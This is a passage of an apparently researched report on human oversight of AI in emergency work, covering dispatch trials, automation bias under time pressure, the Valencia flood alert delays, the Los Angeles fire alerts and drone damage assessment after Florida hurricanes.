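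The alerts also barely changed what dispatchers did. On average, dispatchers recognized an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after one would have appeared when alerts were hidden. They had some reason for caution, since more than four in five of the alerts they saw were wrong. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool also gave no reasons for its predictions. A dispatcher therefore could not quickly tell a good alert from a bad one. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

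Whether the dispatchers were too cautious depends on how many ambulances were free. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every alert, including the hidden ones, would have led dispatchers to recognize 54 more arrests. It would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 percent, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognized. A city with ambulances to spare might well accept the extra trips. After an earthquake, the same false alert would do much more harm, because each unnecessary trip could leave an injured person waiting.

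The trial included only calls that triggered an alert, so it can't show whether dispatchers listened less carefully when the software gave none. The software missed about 170 confirmed arrests. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of 18 studies, describes a later analysis by Blomberg's group of the errors. Missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. Dispatchers hear the same misleading words, so they may miss many of the same calls.

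When dispatchers in the trial saw no alert, they could not tell whether the software had detected no cardiac arrest, its alert was being withheld, or it was offline. This uncertainty may have kept them from relying on the software. A reliable commercial version that showed every alert would remove the uncertainty, giving dispatchers one less reason to keep listening for an arrest. A dispatch center could measure the effect by comparing how often its staff recognize arrests the software misses when it is switched on and when it is off.

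### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

A more recent trial came closer to disaster triage because it concerned who should get an ambulance when there were too few. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two Swedish dispatch centers between 2021 and 2024. When an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting, the dispatcher could press a button to compare them. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the screen was meant to mark the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and chose which patient would get the ambulance.

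The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who proved to be sickest. They measured how sick patients were with the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, that the crew measured on arrival. Ties counted as correct, so choosing at random would have scored 55.7 percent. Dispatchers without advice scored 62.5 percent over 585 comparisons, and those with advice scored 68.3 percent over 660.

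The improvement is plausible but uncertain. It was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing only the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether it is significant. They stopped the trial before reaching their planned 1,500 comparisons, and some dispatchers may have repeated a comparison when the screen gave them no advice. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias.

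The advice clearly influenced decisions, though. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the recommended patient 80.9 percent of the time when they saw the advice and 54.0 percent of the time when they didn't. If they had always followed it, they would have scored an estimated 72.2 percent, so their overrides made the results slightly worse overall. Some overrides may have been sensible, since vital signs don't capture everything that makes a patient's need urgent.

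Neither trial tested why the Swedish dispatchers were more receptive than those in Copenhagen. One likely reason is that the Swedish dispatchers had asked for the advice and had to choose someone anyway. In Copenhagen, the alerts arrived unrequested in the middle of a conversation, were usually wrong, and called for an expensive response.

The Swedish advice may have saved time. The median time from comparison to dispatch was 96 seconds with it and 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation, but it suggests that a person can stay in the loop without slowing the decision.

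### Language models on emergency calls

There is less evidence on newer systems. Lee and colleagues searched for journal studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18, of which only two were randomized trials, the ones in Copenhagen and Sweden. Eleven of the 18 developed a model on past data, and none of these tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

Two studies tested large language models. In one, GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with paramedics 76.5 percent of the time about which ambulance request to prioritize. Agreement rose to 93.8 percent when the paramedics were unanimous, but dispatchers need the least help with those cases. In the other study, physicians judged that a system of language models had given appropriate advice in 91 percent of simulated calls.

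Current models are far more capable than the ones tested, so these scores probably understate what current models could do. But how dispatchers would respond to a more capable model is still unknown, and some cities, such as Seattle, are going ahead with AI in dispatch anyway.

### What a countdown does to people who use AI advice

Dispatch trials can't easily separate the effect of time pressure from everything else that happens on a call. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) used an invented task to do so in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying rules to a list of symptoms. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. Its recommendation was the best option 60 percent of the time, acceptable but inferior 20 percent, and wrong 20 percent.

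In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Those under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another for each puzzle, with a recommended limit of 60 seconds. Some people saw the AI's advice at once, some gave their own answer first and could then change it, some had no AI, and others received a random mixture. The researchers measured overreliance as how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

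| | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 55 | 36% | 44% |

In this experiment, time pressure made people who saw the AI's advice first much more likely to follow bad advice, an example of automation bias. They still did far better than people without AI, whose accuracy fell to 51 percent. People could be better off without the AI if it were less accurate or if its errors did more harm than its correct answers did good.

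An earlier experiment in the same study, with 159 people, found no significant increase in overreliance. Those participants alternated between working with and without a timer, and after working with one, they kept hurrying when it was removed. If duty officers do the same, they may not return to careful checking during a quiet spell after a rush of alerts.

Time pressure can also make people ignore good advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to revise their answer usually made them rely on the AI less. People under pressure may keep whichever answer they already have, whether it came from the software or from their own judgment. This would help explain why a late alert had so little effect on dispatchers in Copenhagen, although the trial did not test the idea.

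### When adding a person lowers accuracy

People and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each effect in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scores. Combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23.

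The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. The researchers suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

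If this holds in dispatch centers, giving a person the final say would lower average accuracy wherever the software is clearly better than the person. The results from Sweden fit this pattern. But average accuracy is a narrow measure of oversight, since a reviewer who makes many small mistakes may still be worth having if she stops a rare catastrophic one. The experiments also varied widely, and most asked people to choose from fixed options, whereas a dispatcher can get new information by asking the caller another question.

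People may contribute more if they don't make the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Pooled diagnoses from several people and AI models were more accurate than those of either group alone, because people and models made different mistakes. But even if people worked in parallel, a dispatch center would need several qualified people for each case, and in a disaster it may not have enough to assign one.

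### Remedies and what they cost in seconds

Researchers have tried several ways to make people use AI advice more carefully. Two of them worked, and both took time.

| Remedy | Evidence | Effect | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the person's answer first | Alien puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues | Overreliance of 44% instead of 59% | 14 seconds more per puzzle |
| Make people take longer | Experiments by Rastogi and colleagues | People disagreed with wrong advice 67% of the time instead of 48% | 25 seconds instead of 10 |
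| Show the AI's confidence | Swedish dispatch trial, Spangler and colleagues | No significant change in how often dispatchers followed advice | No separate figure |
| Explain the advice | Pooled experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues | No significant effect on combined performance | Not measured |

Taking an extra 14 seconds to answer before seeing the AI's advice is reasonable for a single irreversible decision, but the delays add up when cases are waiting. At the speeds that Swaroop and colleagues recorded, a person could finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with the advice shown first, and about 22 if they had to answer first. Allowing for accuracy, that gives roughly 22 correct answers against 17. A triage officer with a long queue might therefore help more people by accepting some overreliance on the AI.

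Slowing down only some people, on some cases, would take less time than slowing down everyone. In an exploratory analysis of participants who received mixed kinds of help under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found that those prone to overreliance scored 55 percent on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they answered before seeing it. Other participants gained little from the extra step. The tendency to overrely was stable enough to predict from the first half of a session, so software could in principle identify who needs slowing down.

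Rastogi and colleagues instead gave people more time when the AI was unsure and less when it was confident. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reports that this improved the joint accuracy of people and AI when Rastogi's team combined it with explanations.

In Sweden, showing dispatchers the AI's confidence without changing the time they had did not help them judge when to follow its recommendations. The screen marked confident recommendations in red and less confident ones in orange. The colors were informative, since the confident recommendations were correct 78.5 percent of the time and the others 67.4 percent. Dispatchers still followed the two kinds almost equally often, at 81.7 and 80.3 percent.

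Even a dispatcher who used the colors perfectly might have gained little. The researchers estimated that if the software had decided the high-confidence cases and dispatchers the rest, the score would have been 71.8 percent, about the same as always following the software. Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if that person judges them better than the software does, and these dispatchers apparently did not.

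Findings from the puzzles may not carry over to trained responders. The participants were members of the public with no expertise, everything they needed was on the screen, and mistakes harmed nobody. Dispatchers have routines and experience, which can protect them from bad advice but can also lead them to dismiss good advice. The AI in the puzzles also gave a wrong or inferior answer 40 percent of the time. A current model might make far fewer errors, but people would then have less practice spotting them.

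### A comparison of people and software in disaster scenarios

An agency may be tempted to let software decide alone if it is more accurate than its human supervisors. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system was right 88 percent of the time in disaster scenarios, compared with 63.3 percent for human operators. The paper describes the system as 39 percent more accurate, which is a relative figure; the difference is about 25 percentage points.

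The 61 human operators were volunteers, disaster victims and "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief, but only 12 were stakeholders. They saw no AI advice, and the paper describes no time limit. The study therefore compares people with software, but doesn't test how well people oversee software or how they perform in an emergency.

Each scenario consisted of five labeling tasks. Participants judged whether a tweet and its picture were informative, what kind of humanitarian need a post showed, and how severe the damage was in a social media post, a satellite image and a drone image. They gained one point for a correct label and lost five for a wrong one. The program drew each item at random, so the five items did not describe the same disaster. Participants who asked for more information lost a point and received a different item, whereas a real emergency manager would ask for a better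 view of the same building.

The answer key also favored the software. When Dcruz and colleagues simplified the damage categories in existing image collections, they counted minor damage as "major damage" in the satellite images but as "no damage" in the drone images. The software learned such conventions from thousands of labeled examples, while participants had only a short training exercise. A participant who correctly saw minor damage could therefore lose five points.

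The scores are also hard to reconcile. The software reportedly earned the maximum of five points in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, yet its average was only 1.4. Most of its lead over people did not come from the paper's proposed decision-making framework, because the image and text classifiers' most confident label was already correct 82 percent of the time.

Dcruz and colleagues blame disaster fatigue for lower accuracy among people who completed many scenarios. They base this on one heavy user from each group, but the volunteer who completed the most scenarios was slightly more accurate than the average volunteer. Fatigue is a serious concern in long emergencies, but this study barely measures it.

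### Whether medics will hand over triage decisions

*In the Moment*, a program run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, tests whether people will delegate difficult triage decisions to algorithms. Its manager, Matt Turek, describes a difficult decision as one where trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists (DARPA, 2023). Researchers can't score accuracy in such cases, so they measure how closely an algorithm's priorities match those of a trusted person. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents this alignment score as a way to establish how much trust is appropriate.

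In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured morally contentious priorities in 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. These priorities included how far a medic favors casualties from his own unit, whether he considers patients' responsibility for what happened, how much weight he gives his own safety, and whether he stays with current patients or searches for more. The researchers then showed each participant decisions by AI systems that matched his priorities to different degrees.

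Participants trusted an AI more when its priorities were closer to theirs, but the correlation was weak (0.22 to 0.23), explaining about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Those willing to delegate chose an AI that matched their priorities over an unmatched one in 85 percent of forced choices. This suggests which AI a medic would prefer if he had to use one, but doesn't show that he would rather use an AI than decide himself, or that more casualties would survive.

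Trust based on shared priorities could also weaken oversight. A medic who favors his own unit may see nothing wrong when an AI does the same, though a casualty from another unit would have good reason to object. An overseer with different priorities might notice more such problems. The program is moving toward less supervision. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Kitware, one of the contractors, describes the second phase, which began in April 2025, as aimed at "human-off-the-loop delegation." That phase also extends the work to cybersecurity.

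Research on machines that examine casualties has done less to settle what the human supervisor should do. In autumn 2025 DARPA held a field competition in Georgia for systems that assess life-threatening injuries after a mass-casualty event. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes robots that took part in an earlier round. They combined incomplete sensor data into a triage assessment and performed better with this method in field tests. The designers left for future work the interface for communicating uncertainty to a human operator and the safeguards for human oversight.

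Such an interface should give the operator something to do. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) cites triage experiments by Van den Bosch and colleagues in which people stayed more engaged when the machine advised them or took over specific tasks than when it triaged autonomously. Designers can also reserve some judgments for people in advance. The Aerial Remote Triage System, for example, has a "violet" category for cases where it would be unethical to classify someone as dead from a distance.

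## Flood and fire warnings that wait for an official

Floods and wildfires usually leave minutes or hours for a decision, and in many places an official must approve a public warning before it goes out. The first three failures described here, one in Valencia and two in Los Angeles, did not involve AI. They show how review steps already work under pressure, and an agency that adds AI to its warnings will usually send the output through the same officials and procedures.

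### The Valencia alert of October 29, 2024

The storm that hit the Spanish province of Valencia was a *dana*, a pool of cold high-altitude air that can bring torrential rain to the Mediterranean coast. The official death toll is 232, according to Ara's *The judge of the dana raises to 232 the number of deaths* (2026).

The forecasts were good. José Ángel Núñez heads climatology in the region for AEMET, Spain's state weather agency. He told an inquiry in the lower house of parliament (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026) that the agency had mentioned a possible strong dana nine days ahead and issued a special warning two days ahead. At 7:36 a.m. on the day, it issued a red warning for 180 mm of rain in 12 hours, the red threshold in the region's own flood plan. Núñez had his agency's reputation to defend, but the judge investigating the disaster has also called the forecasts accurate.

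He argued that officials had to act on the forecast instead of waiting for the water. In the ravines south of the city of Valencia, a flood can travel from the headwaters to the coastal lagoon in an hour and a half to two hours, and it can arrive under a clear sky. At noon Núñez was already warning on regional radio that the ravines were swollen, although no rain was falling on the coast.

Spain's ES-Alert system sends a message to every phone in a chosen area, and in Valencia the regional government decides when to use it. By that afternoon the emergency had reached level 2, which put Salomé Pradas, the regional minister for justice and the interior, in command. Jorge Suárez, the deputy director of emergencies, told the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) that his staff had instructions not to send the message until the plan's director authorized it. He thought no technician in Spain would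 issue a mass alert on his own authority.

Most of the times below come from Suárez's testimony to the deputies and to the judge. Ara's *A senior Emergency Services official claims that Salomé Pradas* (2025) is the source for his testimony to the judge. Several of the times are approximate, and Pradas disputes parts of his account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:36 a.m. | AEMET issues the red warning |
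| 2:30 p.m. | Firefighters stop watching the ravines, including the Poyo |
| 5:10 p.m. | The emergency coordination meeting begins |
| 5:15 p.m. | Suárez suggests a mass phone message for Utiel, an inland town where people are stranded on roofs |
| 5:38 p.m. | He suggests one for towns below the Forata dam, telling people to get to high ground |
| 6:00 p.m. | The Poyo ravine begins to overflow; Pradas suspends the remote part of the meeting |
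| 6:38 p.m. | Staff have an agreed text ready to send |
| 6:43 p.m. | The river authority emails a warning of extraordinary flow in the Poyo |
| After 7:00 p.m. | Pictures and calls from mayors alert the meeting to the flooding |
| 8:11 p.m. | The first alert goes out, asking people to avoid travel |
| 8:57 p.m. | A second alert tells people to stay home and move to higher areas |

Officials spent much of the time in discussion. José Miguel Basset, then head of the provincial fire service, worried that Suárez's first text would set off a stampede. His worry had some basis, since people who flee a flood by car can drown on the road. By Suárez's account, Pradas and other senior officials then wanted to tell the mayors before the public. Staff set up a video call, but no mayor connected. The officials also debated whether Pradas had the legal power to confine people to their homes, and they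 asked for changes to the wording, including the spelling of Valencian words. In the Congreso de los Diputados, a deputy later read out messages that Pradas had received from 7:54 p.m., urging her not to confine the province.

Pradas's lawyers deny that any of this held up the alert. They say the debate about confinement ran in parallel and the draft already covered the warning to mayors. Pradas says she first saw a text shortly before 7 p.m. Even by her account, more than an hour passed before the message reached anyone's phone.

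The judge found that a technician validated the alert in 2 minutes and 35 seconds, according to Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*. Typing up the agreed text took about 25 minutes. A chatbot might have saved most of that time, but it would not have shortened the 93 minutes that followed.

The officials were also watching the wrong river, the Magro, where they feared that the Forata dam would collapse. The Poyo ravine caused the vast majority of the deaths. The emergency line took 2,438 calls between 5 and 6 p.m. and some 19,000 that day, and Suárez said that nobody had time to sort them for the meeting. The river authority's email about the Poyo did not reach the meeting either. The official responsible for monitoring testified that he had not forwarded it because five people from the authority were already taking part. In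 Sterz and colleagues' terms, the people who could send the alert lacked epistemic access, while the people with some of the information lacked causal power. The central government couldn't send the alert under the region's plan. Diari València's *Head of Civil Protection Confirms Central Government Requested Es-Alert for DANA* reports a civil protection official's testimony that Madrid had called during a break to ask why the alert had not gone out.

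Review delayed the message and also made it worse. Suárez's handwritten draft included an instruction to get to high ground. This was cut from the agreed version, apparently because it sounded alarming, and did not reach the public until the second alert, 46 minutes after the first at 8:11 p.m. La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025) quotes the judge's view that the first alert was wrong in content as well as late, since many victims died at home, in garages or in the street.

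We can't tell how many people an earlier alert would have saved. The judge's view that a message at 5:20 p.m. would have been fully effective seems too strong, because Suárez's suggestions at that stage concerned Utiel and then the towns below the dam, not the towns along the Poyo. He told deputies he could not know whether sending the agreed text by 6:45 would have saved lives. Still, an early alert for one area would not have prevented a later one for another, and it might have made people elsewhere take the rain more seriously.

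Judge Nuria Ruiz Tobarra is still conducting a criminal investigation of Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, the former regional secretary for emergencies. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that in October she saw clear indications that the two could have prevented deaths in La Torre, an outlying district of Valencia. Marco's *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (2026) reports that in November she added that telling people to stay indoors was the wrong advice for ground floors and garages. These are an investigating judge's allegations, and no court has yet tried them.

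The judge also asked to investigate the region's former president, Carlos Mazón, but the regional high court refused in March 2026. According to Ara's *The Valencian High Court rejects indicting Mazón*, regional law gives sole command of an emergency to the head of the relevant department, so the court found that Mazón had no specific duty to act. The judge has extended her inquiry to April 2027 (Barrionuevo, 2026, *La jueza alarga hasta abril de 2027 la causa de la DANA*).

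### A late order and a mistaken alert in Los Angeles

The Eaton fire broke out soon after 6 p.m. on January 7, 2025, in the hills above Altadena, in Los Angeles County. Neighborhoods east of Lake Avenue received evacuation orders that evening. West Altadena, where nearly all of the deaths occurred, received its order at about 3:25 a.m., about nine hours after the fire began.

In September 2025, the McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, published an after-action review commissioned by the county. It found that fire staff in the field had suggested evacuating the foothills farther west around midnight, but the order came more than three hours later. As in Valencia, someone had made a useful suggestion in time but couldn't act on it alone. The review described outdated and unclear policies on who could order an evacuation, an understaffed emergency management office, and agencies whose software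 did not share information. It did not blame any one person. High winds had also grounded the aircraft that would normally have shown commanders where the fire was.

Two days later, the county made the opposite mistake. At about 4 p.m. on January 9, an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth fire, on the county's western edge, went to phones across a county of nearly 10 million people. A correction followed about 20 minutes later. A May 2025 report by Representative Robert Garcia's office found that the operator had drawn the right area on the map, but the area never reached the federal system that passes alerts to phone carriers, probably because of a network fault. Without it, the alert went to the whole county, and the software did not warn the operator that the area was missing.

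A person had therefore checked and approved a correct alert, and the error entered afterward, so more careful reading would not have caught it. The operator needed a final screen showing the area the federal system had received and an estimate of how many phones the alert would reach. The wording made the error worse because it referred to a warning "in your area" without naming the fire or a place, so someone 40 miles from the flames could not tell from the text that the alert was not for her.

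### Where AI enters a warning

Machine-learning models now contribute to the forecasts behind many warnings. During the 2025 hurricane season, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began consulting a cyclone model from Google DeepMind alongside older models based on physics. They compare the models' predictions and write the official forecast themselves. They have hours to do this, and when the predictions differ, they can see that the forecast is uncertain.

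Longer forecasts, like Google's river predictions of up to seven days, help only if somebody uses the extra time. Officials in Valencia had a red warning more than ten hours before the Poyo overflowed. A model that turned rainfall into expected flow for each ravine might have helped them more than a longer forecast, by alerting them to the Poyo while everyone was discussing the dam. Software that grouped emergency calls by place might have done the same. Either would have given the officials better information and left the decision to them.

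Fire cameras are the clearest case of a quick human check. In California, ALERTCalifornia's cameras scan the hills, and software marks anything that looks like smoke. Staff at a CAL FIRE command center compare the image with views from other cameras and decide whether to send a crew. They can often dismiss fog, dust or factory steam in well under a minute. CAL FIRE said that in the first two months of its 2023 trial, the system flagged 77 fires before anyone called 911. That figure doesn't show how many false detections staff had to reject, which determines their workload.

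Checking a camera image loses very little (*l* is small in the review-step formula) and can save a wasted trip. The check is also separate from the decision to warn the public. A dispatcher can send one engine to look at some smoke, and the crew's report gives better information to the official who decides whether to warn the public. The absence of a camera alert is less reliable than an alert, since a ridge can hide a fire from the camera. Calls from the public still matter because they don't depend on the cameras.

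### Checking a drafted alert

Emergency managers are most interested in using AI to write alerts. Most agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but Bittle reports that most experts believe its use is already pervasive in state and local disaster departments. Chatbots appeal to managers because they are good at writing plain sentences, while managers tend to use jargon and leave out things they assume people know.

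An official who checks a draft has to verify its facts, which takes longer than reading it. Research on warnings, going back to work by Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen in 1990, suggests that a good alert includes the sender, the hazard, its location, its arrival time and what to do. The official needs a different source to check each of these. The location has to match the final map, the hazard has to match what the forecasters or gauges show, and the advice has to be safe for everybody who receives it, including someone in a basement. The Los Angeles alert failed on location, and the first Valencia alert failed on advice.

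The graphic of Hurricane Isaias's winds that the Alabama county manager made with a chatbot got the hazard wrong. Bittle reports that a meteorologist raised the problem only after publication. Sting jets are a specialized subject, and a county manager could hardly judge a map of one by looking at it. A call to the local forecast office before posting would have been a useful check, and it might have taken a few minutes. A polished graphic makes that call seem less necessary, even though a chatbot can make a wrong map look as professional as a right one.

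Experiments on health messages suggest that AI can draft good messages but that people may still distrust them. Elise Karinshak and colleagues (2023) compared pro-vaccination messages written by GPT-3, an early language model, with messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Participants rated the AI's messages as more effective, but they preferred messages that carried no AI label. The researchers had chosen which AI messages to show, so the result supports AI drafting only with human supervision. In experiments by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024), people also rated news headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, even if the headlines were true. Neither study tested people in danger or under time pressure. Current models write far better than GPT-3 did, but they still need information about which streets are flooding.

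Agencies can do much of the checking before an emergency. They can write warning templates, have lawyers and translators approve them, and leave only the place and time to fill in. A flash flood template that already told people to move upstairs would have spared the officials in Valencia the arguments about tone, spelling and legal powers. AI could help write and translate such templates, and staff would then only have to check the place and time during the flood.

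### Sending automatically or waiting for approval

The Valencia flood is a strong case for sending alerts automatically. If a ravine responds in two hours at most, a 93-minute delay uses up at least three-quarters of the time available to warn people. Earthquake alerts already go out without approval because seconds matter, and some aid funds release money when a forecast passes an agreed trigger. Flood alerts could likewise go out automatically when rainfall or river flow passes a set level.

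Choosing the trigger level is difficult. A rule based on AEMET's red warning would have sent an alert at 7:36 a.m., long before the flood, but if the alert had gone only to the wettest places, it could have missed many people in danger who lived where little rain was falling. A rule based on flow in the Poyo would have alerted the right towns but left less time, and a broken gauge could have stopped the alert. Officials who know the area can allow for such gaps. Mayors knew that their streets were flooding before the people in the meeting did, and a rainfall threshold can't take that kind of information into account.

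Evacuation is another reason to keep an official involved, because moving people can kill them. When Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, roughly 100 people died in the evacuation, including 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire. Someone has to judge whether the roads are open and whether hospital patients would be safer staying where they are. This argument is much weaker for an alert that tells people to keep away from ravines and go upstairs, because most of them lose only an hour if no flood comes.

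Officials also fear that false alerts will make people ignore the next one. The evidence is mixed:

- Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied US tornadoes and found more casualties in areas with more recent false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.
- JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in the southeastern United States and found little sign that false tornado alarms made them complacent.
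- Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) interviewed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996. Few said that an unnecessary evacuation for Hurricane Bertha had influenced what they did when Hurricane Fran approached weeks later.

The tornado study by Simmons and Sutter deserves the most weight on harm because it counted deaths and injuries, while the surveys relied on self-reports. But it compared places, and those with many false alarms may differ in other ways. Tornado warnings are also frequent enough for people to learn the local false-alarm rate, which is harder with flood alerts that sound once every few years. Explaining a false alarm afterward may help, since people who know why an alert went out can tell a reasonable precaution from a mistake. The findings justify care in setting a threshold, but not holding back an alert for an hour and a half when people are already on their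 roofs.

Accountability is the remaining argument for approval. Spanish judges can ask who was in command on October 29 because the law assigned command to a person. If the alert had depended on an automatic rule, they would have to ask who chose the threshold and who maintained the gauges, perhaps years earlier. That would be harder, but possible if someone had signed the rule. Personal responsibility can also delay an alert, because an official who doubts her legal powers and expects to be blamed for a panic has reasons to wait for another opinion.

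An agency could set the level of oversight according to what people are being told to do. Advice that would do little harm if wrong could go out automatically above a threshold, with an official on the loop to cancel or correct it. Orders to evacuate or to stay confined would still need approval. For the cases in between, a time limit could replace open-ended discussion. Staff would propose an alert, and it would go out after ten minutes unless the official stopped it. Under this rule, the text that was ready in Valencia at 6:38 p.m. would have gone out by 6:48 unless somebody had objected. It would still have lacked the advice to go upstairs, and it might have reached the wrong towns, so the time limit would work best with message templates and better river monitoring.

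Officials can also act quickly without such a rule. On September 28, 2025, the Valencian government sent an ES-Alert at 3:28 p.m., shortly after AEMET's red warning and before the storm arrived, according to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025). The DANA judge asked for a report on how the government had done so.

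## Checking AI damage maps after hurricanes and earthquakes

Search teams have to decide where to look before anyone has surveyed the damage. They find most survivors in the first 72 hours, so people have up to three days to check a damage map and act on it. Checking the map in that time is hard because the images can take a day or two to arrive and a large city has far more buildings than a small team can examine.

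### From an image to a damage label

Most damage models that work on photographs follow the same steps:

1. A drone, aircraft or satellite photographs the area.
2. Software joins the pictures into a map on which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.
3. It lays existing outlines of buildings or roads over the map.
4. The model labels the pixels by level of damage, for example from "no damage" to "destroyed." Some models compare pictures from before and after the disaster, while others use only the later ones.
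5. Software adds up the pixels inside each outline and gives the building a single label.

Radar satellites send out their own signal, which passes through cloud, and software looks for places where the returning signal has changed abruptly. This covers large areas quickly but gives less detail about each building.

Responders use the labels to choose which neighborhoods to search, where to send engineers and which roads to take. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, Zooniverse, a volunteer research website, asked people to mark blocked roads and damaged bridges in images so that the World Food Programme and its partners could plan supply routes. Aid agencies can also use damage maps to help decide who receives aid.

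Clouds often delay usable satellite images. When an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab could not map the damage at first because clouds covered the area. Usable images reached the lab almost 24 hours after the earthquake (Fortune, 2025), and its model could not start labeling buildings until then.

### The drone system at Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Drones can fly below the clouds and take much more detailed pictures than satellites. But at recent US disasters, drone teams delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of pictures a day, more than the specialists on the scene could examine.

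In August and September 2024, researchers at Texas A&M University ran a damage model on drone images of Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes this as the first known operational use of such a system with small drones. The model assessed 415 buildings, 222 after Debby and 193 after Helene, in about 18 minutes of computing time.

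Those 18 minutes were a tiny part of the total delay. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*, report that the researchers waited about a day for each set of images after hearing that it existed, because field teams had weak wireless connections and more urgent uses for them. In one case somebody carried the images to emergency managers by hand, and the model could not run until the drone team had gone home. Putting a computer in the drone team's truck might have saved most of that day, while a faster model would have made almost no difference.

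The researchers inspected all of the model's output before passing it to emergency managers, and at Dekle Beach they caught a serious failure. The field team had shrunk its image to send it faster, so each pixel covered 25.3 cm of ground. In an image taken at Mayo the day before, each pixel covered 1.65 cm, fine enough to show individual roof tiles. The researchers judged the Dekle Beach labels invalid and withheld them. When they later obtained the full-size image, the model changed its label for 82.6 percent of the buildings. The 415 buildings appear to include those at Dekle Beach, in which case responders never received some of the labels.

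Another problem is that existing building outlines often don't line up with drone images, so the model may be judging part of a roof and part of the lawn. The researchers moved the outlines of 46 buildings at Dekle Beach by hand, which took time and changed 39.1 percent of the labels. That figure matches 18 of 46 buildings and the earlier percentage matches 38 of 46, so both probably describe one small community. They measure how often labels changed, not how often they were wrong.

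The check at Dekle Beach worked because the people doing it had built the model and knew what kind of image it needed. An emergency manager who received only a map of colored rooftops would have had little chance of noticing the problem. Some managers could not open the map. During Debby, the emergency operations center had one specialist in mapping software, who was soon overloaded, so the researchers also began sending spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

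The team has since trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies in the system's uses and limits, including which way its errors tend to go. The practitioners mostly asked how the output would fit into their existing work. Only one of their questions concerned how the researchers had evaluated the model, though they had reason to ask more. The researchers had tested it on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Averaged across the damage categories, the model scored 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing.

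Nine of the 21 practitioners who answered a survey after the training expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said maybe and one said no. Manzini and colleagues regard human oversight as "the only practical safeguard" for now, but they also say the system cannot keep depending on their manual review, because they may not be available in the next disaster. They have not yet measured whether the labels sped up or improved any decision.

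### The roads labeled clear

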